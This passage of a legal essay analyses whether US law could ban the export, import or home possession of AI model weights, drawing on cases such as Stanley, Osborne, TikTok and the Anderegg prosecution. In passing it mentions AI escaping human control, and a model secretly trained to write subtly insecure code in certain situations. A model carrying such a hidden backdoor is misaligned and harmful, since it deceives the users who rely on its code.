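On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which is weaker than repeal. Either way, developers had no working export rule on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later.

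Sanctions law has a stronger exemption. Presidents often impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but the 1988 Berman Amendment stops them from using it to block trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, and two federal judges blocked the ban partly because of this amendment.

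Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too. That argument would be easier to make for open weights, because the Treasury has read the exemption to cover works that already exist rather than works made to order. A weights file exists before anyone downloads it, while a chatbot writes each answer on request. But a court would still have to decide whether billions of numbers are "informational", which is much the same question as whether they express anything.

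Neither exemption is secure. Commerce wrote the exclusion for published software and can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for ready-to-print files for gun parts. The Berman Amendment limits what a president can do under IEEPA, but Congress can pass a new statute, as it did for TikTok.

### National security and help with crimes

The 2024 law at issue in *TikTok v. Garland* barred American app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it within 270 days. The government feared that China could collect users' data and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, but relied only on the concern about data collection. It found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have been enough. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and welcomed the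 Court's choice not to rely on manipulation, but said he doubted that the law was content-neutral.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful to the government when a law targets the content of speech. An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organisations. A federal law made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. The Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld the law, six to three. It accepted the government's view that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence, and it did not require proof that any particular attack was coming.

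Mark and Scher see *Holder* as a way to justify licensing based on harms that haven't happened yet. They think the analogy works better for biological weapons than for AI escaping human control, which some judges may find too abstract. They also argue that publishing a dangerous model would strengthen terrorists much as training them does. That comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the law in *Holder* covered only help given to a designated group in coordination with it or under its direction. The Court stressed that Americans could still say whatever they liked independently. Someone who posts weights publicly is not coordinating with a terrorist group or acting under its direction, even if a member downloads them.

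Prosecutors can also use the exception for speech that is integral to a crime. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars. The Court held that Missouri could stop the picketing because the company would have broken the state's competition law by agreeing. The exception can apply to published instructions too. In 1997 a federal appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help murderers.

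Someone who trains a model to run ransomware attacks and gives it to a criminal gang would probably fall within this exception, even if the weights are speech. A company that publishes a general-purpose model knowing that a few strangers will misuse it probably would not. Congress couldn't make publication itself a crime and then call the weights integral to that crime, because the exception requires a separate offence that the publication helps bring about.

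### Three possible laws

If weights are not speech, Congress would need only a rational reason to make publishing any AI model's weights a crime. The fact that nobody can take back a model once it is published would be enough. An essay in Lawfare defends restrictions on dangerous weights on the ground that they target what the weights do, not what they express. A ban on publishing any model's weights would still face the separate claim that people need open models as tools for reading and writing.

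If weights are speech, the ban would probably fail. A court might well apply intermediate scrutiny, because the ban covers every model regardless of its output, although a rival essay in Lawfare favours strict scrutiny for language models. Even under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, the ban covers too much. It would forbid publishing the three numbers in the junk-mail filter and the small models that interpretability researchers share, neither of which could help anyone attack a power grid.

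A narrower law could require a licence only for models whose measured danger exceeds a threshold. If weights are not speech, this is ordinary safety regulation, and most lawsuits would be about whether the agency followed its own rules. Mark adds that due process requires the law to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

If weights are speech, the level of scrutiny would depend largely on what the licensing test measures. One possible test records whether a model breaks into a simulated computer network. Because that test measures what the model does to machines, the licence would look content-neutral, like the copyright law in *Corley*. A test made up of questions about growing a pathogen is more likely to make the law content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about tailoring. Developers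 would say that the government could control laboratory supplies instead, or that people can already download a model just as capable. The second objection would be hard to answer, so a sensible law would exempt models no more dangerous than those already public, much as the Diffusion Rule did. With that exemption, a clear threshold and the *Freedman* safeguards, a licensing law would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, and a better chance than either of the other two laws.

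The last possibility is a ban on models from one country, most likely China. In July 2026 Masnick reported talk of restricting Chinese models, based on nearly the same arguments politicians used against TikTok. If weights are not speech, Congress could probably pass such a ban under its power over foreign trade. The Berman Amendment might still prevent a president from imposing one alone under IEEPA.

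If weights are speech, the precedents offer some support to both sides. Chinese companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to read or republish their work do, as Lamont did with the *Peking Review*. *TikTok* helps the government little, partly because an offline model sends no data to China. The law in that case also let TikTok continue under a new owner, but someone who downloads open weights already controls the copy, so the Chinese developer has nothing to sell.

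The government's most promising reason is that a developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code in certain situations, which users would struggle to detect. That concern is about the model's function, and evidence of it in a particular model would support restricting that model. A much weaker reason would be that Chinese models repeat their government's opinions. Mark and Scher note that DeepSeek's R1 avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square protests, but a ban for that reason would be content-based and close to the postal law that the Court struck down in *Lamont*. Americans have also retrained Chinese models and published the results. The government would have difficulty enforcing the ban against an American who had removed the political refusals, because it would be stopping that person from publishing a model that talks freely about Tiananmen Square.

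## Whether the state may punish someone for merely keeping a file

A ban on publishing a model doesn't cover the copies people already have, so a legislature would have to make keeping them a crime. The main obstacle would be the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which bars states from punishing people for keeping obscene films at home, even though states may ban their sale.

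### Films in a desk drawer

Police in Georgia suspected Robert Stanley of taking illegal bets and got a warrant to search his house. They found three reels of film in a desk drawer and watched them on his projector. Georgia prosecuted him for possessing obscene matter, a felony that carried one to five years in prison, and a jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall based his opinion on a right to receive information and ideas, whatever their social worth, which bars the state from trying to control what people think. He also relied on a right to be free from unwanted government intrusion, especially at home. Marshall wrote that the government has "no business" deciding which books or films a person may enjoy alone at home.

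Georgia had argued that it could protect Stanley's mind from obscenity, that obscenity might lead him to commit crimes, and that it needed the possession law to enforce its ban on distribution. Marshall rejected all three arguments. The third matters most for weights, because officials would probably defend a possession ban the same way, by arguing that they can't catch everyone who passes on a copy and so need to punish anyone who has one.

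Later decisions confined *Stanley* to the home. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), the Court let the government prosecute a man for selling obscene booklets by post to adults. In *United States v. Orito* (1973), it let the government prosecute a man for carrying obscene films on commercial flights. On the same day, it held that the government could stop people importing obscene films even for private use. An adult may therefore keep such a film at home but has no right to buy it, import it or take it on a plane to another state.

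*Stanley* would be equally little help to someone accused of publishing or downloading weights. It could help only with the charge of keeping them.

### Photographs of real children

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court declined to extend *Stanley* to child sexual abuse material. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's home. The Court held that Ohio could punish people for possessing such pictures, but it ordered a new trial because of faulty jury instructions. Marshall was one of three dissenters.

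The majority said that Georgia had been trying to regulate Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children. It gave three reasons for letting Ohio punish possession even inside the home. Doing so would reduce demand, so producers would abuse fewer children. The photographs were a permanent record of the abuse, and their existence kept hurting the victims. Abusers also showed such pictures to other children to persuade them to take part.

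In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because nobody had abused a child to make the images. The government argued that abusers might use the images to groom children, but the Court held that the government can't ban material for adults because a child might see it. The government also argued that the images might encourage viewers to commit crimes, but the Court found that link too remote. The Court thought it implausible that computer-generated images kept the market for real ones alive, since few producers would risk prison if a legal substitute sold just as well. To the argument that prosecutors might be unable to tell real images from artificial ones, the Court answered that the government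 may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law. It covers only obscene images, but it applies even if the child in the picture doesn't exist.

### Anderegg's laptop

That law led to the closest case so far to a prosecution for keeping weights at home. Federal prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, with add-ons that enabled it to generate images of genitals. They say he used it to make obscene pictures of children who don't exist and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported him. The Independent reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them abuse material.

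Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor, but not with possessing the model. In 2025 a federal trial judge dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and left the other three in place. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, wrote that the court had "some concerns" about the lines the Supreme Court had drawn but was not free to redraw them.

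The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, according to the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Under the same reasoning, prosecutors couldn't treat keeping a model as a matter of interstate commerce rather than private possession just because it had been downloaded. They could still charge someone with the download itself if a law forbade it at the time.

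The government's remaining arguments had already failed in 2002. Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should revisit the subject in a suitable case, because AI-generated images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the Court needs to clarify the law. As of early December 2026, the government is not known to have asked the Court to hear the case.

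The Eighth Circuit took a stricter view of related facts in 2025, when it upheld Eddie Seaton's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity whether or not the children are real, according to Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The two results are compatible because Seaton was convicted of receiving the images, and *Stanley* protects only keeping them. But the Eighth Circuit's reasoning leaves little room to apply *Stanley*, so a defendant there who had made the images at home might not do as well as Anderegg.

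### Keeping something for what it does

Marshall wrote in a footnote that *Stanley* left governments free to ban possession of narcotics, firearms and stolen goods, because most laws of that kind involve no First Amendment right. *Stanley* therefore protects possession at home only if the item has something to do with reading, watching or thinking.

If courts decide that weights are merely functional, *Stanley* gives them no more protection than it gives a gun. The owner could respond that *Stanley* protected the possession of obscene films, which are also outside the First Amendment. But obscene films are outside it because of what they communicate, and a purely functional file communicates nothing.

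The owner can argue more strongly for a right to weights as tools for reading and writing by describing how people use a language model. Someone who asks an offline model about atheism or adultery is doing something close to what Marshall had in mind, reading alone at home about whatever he likes.

The harder case is a single model that can discuss atheism and also break into a hospital's network. Its owner would say the ban stops him from reading. The government would say it isn't trying to control anyone's thoughts, like Ohio and unlike Georgia. A footnote in *Stanley* gives the government some support. In it, the Court expressly left open whether the state could ban possession of other kinds of recorded material, mentioned a federal law on defence information that could be used to injure the United States, and said "compelling reasons" might justify such laws. A model proven able to attack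 power grids would be closer to that kind of defence information than an obscene film is.

Even if *Stanley* covers weights, it covers them only at home. A law firm that runs a model on its office server to keep clients' secrets from AI companies would need a different argument. A hobbyist who stores a model on a rented cloud server probably would too.

### Danger from the copy and danger from its use

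Osborne's photographs could go on hurting the children in them for as long as the pictures existed. A stored weights file harms nobody unless someone runs the model and does something harmful with the results, and the state can already punish most of those acts. In *Free Speech Coalition* the Court said the government may not ban speech because it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time". A ban on possessing weights would rest largely on that kind of prediction.

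The government could reply that the Court was discussing pictures that might tempt a viewer to commit a crime he could already commit. A powerful model may give its owner a new ability. Legislatures often ban dangerous things before anyone has misused them. For example, federal law makes it a crime to possess the smallpox virus, even in a harmless sealed vial, because nobody could undo a release.

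The distinction between tempting people and equipping them is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether the state may punish possession, because books can equip people too. Congress has made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions intending that someone use them in a violent crime, but it has not made it a crime to own them. The government's argument works if weights are more like the vial, but if they are more like the manual, the government needs much better evidence than a general fear of misuse.

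*Anderegg* suggests how much better the government's evidence would have to be. The Supreme Court had left open whether the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between artificial images and child abuse. The Seventh Circuit noted that prosecutors had instead repeated arguments from their brief in *Free Speech Coalition*, and its own review of the research was inconclusive. A government defending a ban on weights should therefore bring test results showing that the particular model helps people commit a serious crime that they couldn't commit with the models that remain legal. It would also have to explain why punishing the crime itself would come too late, which is easier to do when the crime could cause a pandemic than when it is fraud.

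### Drying up a market when copies are free

In *Osborne*, the Court assumed that buyers' demand gave producers a reason to abuse more children. The market for open weights differs because downloaders usually pay nothing and the developer finishes the model before anyone downloads it. Making another copy requires no further training and no new victim.

Developers care how many people use their models because a popular open model can attract customers for paid services and help recruit engineers. If a possession ban frightened off American users, publishing would be less rewarding. But much of that reward probably comes from businesses, and a government can forbid business use without searching people's homes. A Chinese developer would also still have users in the rest of the world.

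The market argument is stronger for a model trained on photographs of real abuse. In his separate opinion in *Anderegg*, Lee mentioned research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators. He suggested that AI-generated images might therefore affect the demand for real ones, which would bring back the concerns in *Osborne*. Neither side had raised the point, and the court had no evidence on it. The argument seems weak for a general image generator, because a developer who gathers pictures from all over the internet isn't looking for abuse images and can remove them. But someone who trains a model specifically to produce abuse material has a reason to seek out real images.

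### A model built to make illegal images

Courts are most likely to uphold a ban, such as the Tennessee offence or a similar British one, on models built to make abuse images. The state can rely on *Osborne* if the model's maker used photographs of real children; otherwise, it has to rely on the model's purpose.

*Anderegg* helps the state more than its result suggests. Anderegg still faces a charge of producing the images, so the state could treat a model built to make such images as equipment for a crime, much as burglary laws treat a crowbar held by someone who plans to break into a house. A court that accepted this argument and followed *Anderegg* would, oddly, let a person keep an obscene artificial image at home but not the model that made it.

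The argument is weaker against Stable Diffusion itself, since most people use it for landscapes, logos and other lawful pictures. A law like Tennessee's might cover the components that Anderegg allegedly added, if their maker designed them for images of children, but not the general model. Banning that model too would take a lawful tool away from many people because of what a few do with it.

### Bugging devices, DVD decrypters and gun files

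In existing bans on functional items, legislatures have tried to avoid punishing people who have lawful reasons to own them. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a device while knowing or having reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. A microphone hidden in a smoke alarm might qualify, but an ordinary phone does not, even though it can also be used to record people secretly. The law seems to cover software too, since the seller of StealthGenie, an app for spying on other people's phones, pleaded guilty under it in 2014.

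If a ban on weights used the same wording, it would cover a model trained to run ransomware attacks but not a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking, which is the kind that worries governments most. To ban that kind, a legislature would have to drop the "primarily useful" limit and forbid possession based on what a model can do, regardless of how its owner uses it.

Congress was more lenient with tools that break copy protection. The law under which the publishers of DeCSS lost in court forbids making such tools, importing them, offering them to the public, and breaking certain digital locks. It doesn't forbid possessing the tools, so someone who has kept a copy of DeCSS on a hard drive since 1999 commits no crime under that law by doing so.

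The earlier court cases over files for 3D-printed guns were all about publication, but some states have recently gone further. New Jersey made it a crime to possess such files when its governor approved a bill on 12 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Establishes crime of possessing digital instructions to illegally manufacture firearms*. The offence carries up to 18 months in prison, according to the New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025), which describes the Senate version of the bill.

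The committee's statement is unclear about what prosecutors must prove. One sentence describes a crime of possessing the instructions "with the intent to manufacture" a gun or gun part. Under the next, anyone without a manufacturer's licence who "knowingly possesses" the instructions is guilty. If prosecutors must prove that the owner planned to print a gun, the law punishes an early step towards making one. If they need to prove only that he knew what the file was, the law bans possession itself and would apply to a journalist who had saved the file for a story.

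Washington's law has caused a similar disagreement. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026) regulates "digital firearm manufacturing code", which it defines as design files or other instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer or milling machine to make a gun or certain parts. The House passed the final version by 58 votes to 38, and the governor signed it on 24 March, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Bill actions* (2026). The NRA-ILA (2026), a gun lobby group, says the law bans private individuals from possessing the files, while *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, from the 3D-printing trade publication Fabbaloo, says the law centres on intent.

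Before the bill passed, hobbyists objected that having code on a computer shouldn't be a crime, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *3D printing enthusiasts worry over broad language in WA 'ghost gun' bill*. Anyone making that objection in federal court in New Jersey would first have to present facts showing what the files express, as the Third Circuit requires. Someone who keeps the files at home might also be able to rely on *Stanley*, but the state would answer that he keeps a gun file to make a gun. For model weights, as for gun files, a ban that requires proof of intent would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't punish people who use a model only to read, write or do research. But it would also be much harder to enforce, since two people with identical files may have different plans.

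### Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI

On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the best-known federal bill that could reach people who download models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model".

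The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit importing into the United States any AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after the bill became law. Its penalties come from export-control law. Wilful violators could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Code. Someone who broke the ban unintentionally could still face a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

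A separate part of the bill would bar Americans from transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China. A prosecutor might argue that this covers downloading weights from a Chinese laboratory's website. An individual who violated it could be fined up to $1 million and would lose any federal grants, contracts and licences.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows no amendments or later action. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

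Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, thought the bill unlikely to pass without heavy changes. They pointed out that its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "determine outcomes", which covers practically every program. Chinese engineers have also contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, which AI developers everywhere use, so an American company could break the law by updating its ordinary tools. Gupta and Reddie added that the federal teams who would have to enforce the ban were already overstretched.

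The bill does not make possession an offence. Someone who downloaded R1 before the ban took effect could keep it and run it. Downloading it afterwards from a server in China would probably count as importing it, but the bill doesn't define importing, and someone who copied it from a friend in the United States could argue that the import had already happened.

A ban on imports is easier to defend against *Stanley* than a ban on possession, since the Court has held that people have no right to import obscene films even for private use. The government would still have to deal with *Lamont*, which protected an American's right to receive a Chinese magazine that was not obscene. If weights are speech, R1 has more in common with that magazine than with the films.

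Violations of an import ban would also be hard to prove in court. A copy of R1 downloaded legally before the ban is identical to one downloaded the day after it began, and the dates a computer attaches to a file are easy to change. A legislature could solve that problem by banning possession of every copy, but that law would have to survive a challenge under *Stanley*.

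## Property, gun-rights, fair-notice and state-law limits on a possession ban

If courts decide that weights are not speech, or that a possession ban is justified even if they are, people with copies would still have other arguments. They could cite state laws that protect computing, demand payment for files they have to delete, argue that a model is a weapon under the Second Amendment, or argue that nobody can tell which files the ban covers. Only the last argument, about fair notice, is likely to make much difference, and a careful legislature could address most of it.

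### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor signed the country's first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), limits on privately owning or using computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include software, algorithms and machine learning, and so almost certainly model weights. The test is roughly strict scrutiny, and a Montanan could invoke it without proving that weights are speech. The state might reply that, because the act mentions property and free expression, a challenger must first show that one of them was infringed.

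The act protects only ownership and use "for lawful purposes", so it doesn't help someone who keeps a model to run ransomware attacks. The state could also argue that once possession is a crime, nobody has a lawful purpose for keeping the file. That reading would make the act useless against any ban, so a court would more likely ask what the owner does with the model. If that use is lawful, the state would have to justify the ban. The act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud and protecting children from deepfakes. The list isn't exhaustive, and preventing a pandemic would surely qualify.

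A bigger weakness is that Montana's act is an ordinary statute. One legislature can't bind the next, so a later state law against possessing particular models would override it. In practice the act mostly restrains cities and state agencies. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group whose model bill seems to have inspired the others, wants state constitutions to protect the right, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026).

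Montana had the only right-to-compute law in May 2026, and there is no sign that another state has passed one since. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment on the right to compute in January 2026, as Bill Sponsor's *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6* shows. A separate New Hampshire bill ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio committee approved a bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no full House vote as of August. Similar bills in South Carolina and Virginia were still in the lower house early in the year.

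None of these laws could block a federal ban, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. By its own terms, Montana's act applies only to state and local bodies and does not preempt federal law. California, for example, let patients grow cannabis at home, but federal agents still destroyed Diane Monson's six plants. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid even home-grown cannabis that never left the state, because of its effect on the national market. Congress would have at least as strong a claim to regulate files that people download from other states and countries.

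A state can still refuse to help enforce a federal possession ban. The Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. Montana could likewise keep its police from helping search for weights, leaving the work to federal agents.

### Payment for a deleted file

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent one year and 30 per cent the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them. The Supreme Court held that taking raisins requires compensation just as taking land does. An owner of weights would argue that an order to delete them deprives him of his property at least as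 fully as the raisin order deprived the Hornes of theirs.

The government would answer that it received the raisins, whereas it gains nothing when somebody deletes a file. It could also cite *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which concerned federal rules against selling eagle feathers, even from birds killed legally before the ban. The Court said that traders in old feathered artefacts had no right to compensation, partly because they could still keep the artefacts or give them away. That reasoning supports a ban on selling weights, but it offers much less support for a possession ban, which would stop owners from keeping their copies.

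*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is better for the government. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards, and the Court held that the state did not have to pay for the lost trees. The cedars were lawful to own but endangered other people's property, which is roughly how a government would describe a dangerous model.

Recent cases on bump stocks support arguments both for and against a possession ban. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the government reclassified them as machine guns. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in, and could be prosecuted for knowingly keeping them.

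In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit rejected a claim for compensation by owners of banned bump stocks. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders, October 1, 2021* (2021), the court reasoned that the owners had no established right to keep the devices because a much older federal law already banned machine guns and let officials interpret the ban. That reasoning wouldn't work against someone who downloaded weights when no law restricted them. Judge Wallach reached the same result by relying on the government's general power to protect public safety, and his approach would apply to weights.

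In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bump stock does not turn a rifle into a machine gun, which undermined *McCutchen*. In June 2026 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government, let owners sue over 85,000 destroyed bump stocks. It rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy property doesn't appropriate it, according to Inverse Condemnation's *CFC Govt Ordering Destruction of Bump Stocks Could Be a Physical Taking* (2026). The court decided only that the case could proceed. The owners also had a stronger claim than owners of weights would have under a valid act of Congress, because the bump-stock rule had no legal basis.

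A person who won such a claim over weights would usually collect very little. Compensation covers the owner's loss, and the Court held in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) that the amount owed can be zero. An open-weight model that anyone could download for free had a market price near zero. Deleting it also costs nothing, whereas the bump-stock ruling let the manufacturer, Slide Fire, seek the money it had spent destroying the devices.

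A clinic that had paid $40,000 to fine-tune a model on its own records would have a more serious claim. A developer might too, since the bump-stock ruling also let Slide Fire seek compensation for its patents. But copyright probably doesn't protect weights, and published weights are no longer a trade secret. These claims are for money, so they would make a ban more expensive without stopping it.

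### Whether a model is an "arm"

The Second Amendment protects a right "to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this includes keeping a handgun at home for self-defence. It added that the right extends to "bearable arms" invented since the amendment was written. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Court relied on that principle to set aside a ruling against a woman who carried a stun gun for protection from a violent ex-boyfriend. The Court changed the test for gun laws in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). If the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's history of regulating weapons.

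The owner of a banned model could combine these cases to argue that a model is a new kind of arm, that it fits on a memory stick anyone can carry, and that no early American law restricted anything like it. The owner could add that American export rules once listed encryption software alongside weapons.

Gun-rights writers have come close to arguing that a weights file is itself an arm, but nobody prominent seems to have claimed it. Bearing Arms' *Future Weapons Are Already Protected by Second Amendment* (2025) argues that *Heller* would cover weapons for fighting off hostile robots. Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator: AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment* (2022) discusses firearms with AI built in. Both are about devices that a person could use in a fight.

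The Second Amendment claim is very weak. *Heller* took its definition of "arms" from eighteenth-century dictionaries, which describe weapons, armour and things people pick up to strike each other. To bear arms is to carry them ready for a confrontation. A person can carry model weights on a memory stick but can't use them to fight off an attacker. A model that keeps hackers out of its owner's computer does protect him, but more as a burglar alarm does. The strongest example would be a model that aims an armed drone, but the drone is the weapon and the weights are at most a component. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that even large-capacity magazines are not arms.

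The challenger has to get past this stage before the government must produce any history, as Thomas (2025) explained when he objected to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to Maryland's ban on AR-15 rifles. The Court has since taken up such bans, and on 2 December 2026 it heard arguments about those in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois. Bragg (2026) reports in *Supreme Court asks* that several justices asked whether popularity alone can protect a weapon. A decision should come by summer 2027. A ruling that protected weapons because they are popular might encourage users of popular open models, but it would help them only if a model counted as an arm. No one thinks the Second Amendment covers smartphones, even though they are far more common than AR-15s.

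The argument could also backfire, because an owner who called his model a weapon would concede much of the government's case under *Stanley*. That decision left states free, as far as the First Amendment is concerned, to ban the possession of firearms.

### Defining an altered copy

Due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough that ordinary people can tell what it forbids and police can't enforce it however they like. A ban on weights would have trouble meeting this standard because people constantly alter models.

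The junk-mail filter shows the problem. Its weights are 0.8, −1.5 and −0.2. Suppose a legislature bans it. Somebody compresses the filter by rounding each number to the nearest half, which gives 1, −1.5 and 0. Somebody else merges it with another filter, whose weights are 0.4, −2.1 and 0.6, by averaging each pair of numbers:

(0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6  
(−1.5 − 2.1) / 2 = −1.8  
(−0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.2

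Each of the merged filter's weights differs from the corresponding weight in both parents. Yet the merged and compressed filters both still junk the message that has three exclamation marks and comes from someone the recipient has written to once. Hobbyists merge and compress language models with billions of weights in much the same way.

A legislature could list banned files by their hashes, short values computed from a file's contents. That would be clear, but changing one weight changes the hash, so anyone could evade the ban in a minute. The legislature could instead ban every model "derived from" a listed one. This covers fine-tuned and compressed copies, but it is unclear whether it covers a merge in which the listed model contributes a twentieth of each weight, or a new model trained only on the listed model's answers. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule based its threshold on how much extra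 training a model had received. A developer can check that, but someone who downloads the finished file usually can't.

A ban based on a test score has a similar defect. Unlike a regulator, most owners can't run a hacking test. The score may also depend on the software and instructions used with the model, so two people with identical files could get different results.

Legislators could still write a ban despite these problems. Federal drug law already covers chemicals whose structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug, and courts have mostly rejected vagueness challenges to it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about "bath salts", the Supreme Court said that requiring proof of knowledge eases concerns about vagueness. A law on weights could similarly cover a model only if it descends from a listed model and keeps the dangerous ability that got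 that model listed. It would still be unclear whether the law covered some merged models, but most criminal laws have borderline cases. Courts would demand more precision if weights were speech.

### What the owner has to know

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found an AR-15 in Harold Staples's home that somebody had modified to fire automatically. Owning an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically for him, and the trial judge told the jury that this didn't matter. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun. It reasoned that many Americans innocently own guns and that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to imprison people who made an honest mistake.

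In *Staples*, the Court distinguished guns from hand grenades, whose owners can expect strict regulation. A model sold as a ransomware kit is more like a grenade, while an ordinary language model inside an app is more like the rifle in that case. But *Staples* interprets a statute, so Congress could avoid it by clearly dropping the knowledge requirement. If weights are speech, that would be much harder, because under *Smith v. California*, the bookseller's case, the Constitution requires some knowledge of the contents.

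Suppose a teacher installs a free app that summarises documents offline. The app includes a 3.5-gigabyte file called "engine.bin", which is a compressed, fine-tuned copy of a model that Congress later bans. The app's maker has never mentioned where the file came from.

If the law required no knowledge, the teacher would become a criminal on the day it took effect, just by leaving the app on her laptop. If it followed *Staples*, she would be innocent. She knows she has the app, and may know it uses AI, but she doesn't know the facts that make the file illegal.

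If an update notice names the model and the teacher reads it but keeps the app, prosecutors can probably convict her even if she has never heard of the ban, since ignorance of the law is rarely an excuse. In *McFadden*, the Court gave the example of someone who knows he has heroin but doesn't know that heroin is listed as a controlled drug, and who is guilty anyway. The teacher could cite *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because she had no reason to suspect that she had to. Like Lambert, the teacher simply carried on as before. But courts have rarely extended *Lambert*, and a well-publicised ban would weaken the comparison.

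She wouldn't be guilty just because she didn't bother to read the notice. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it, but carelessness is not enough. A legislature could protect people like her by requiring proof that they knew possession was illegal, and by giving them time to delete a file after being warned.

These protections would make a ban fairer and convictions harder to get, because finding the file on a defendant's laptop would not prove what she knew about it. The best evidence of what she knew would often be the messages and search history on the same laptop.

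## Searching a personal computer for weights

The police would normally need a warrant to open the teacher's laptop and read those messages, but under a possession ban they could get one without any sign of fraud, hacking or other harm.

### Why opening a laptop is a search

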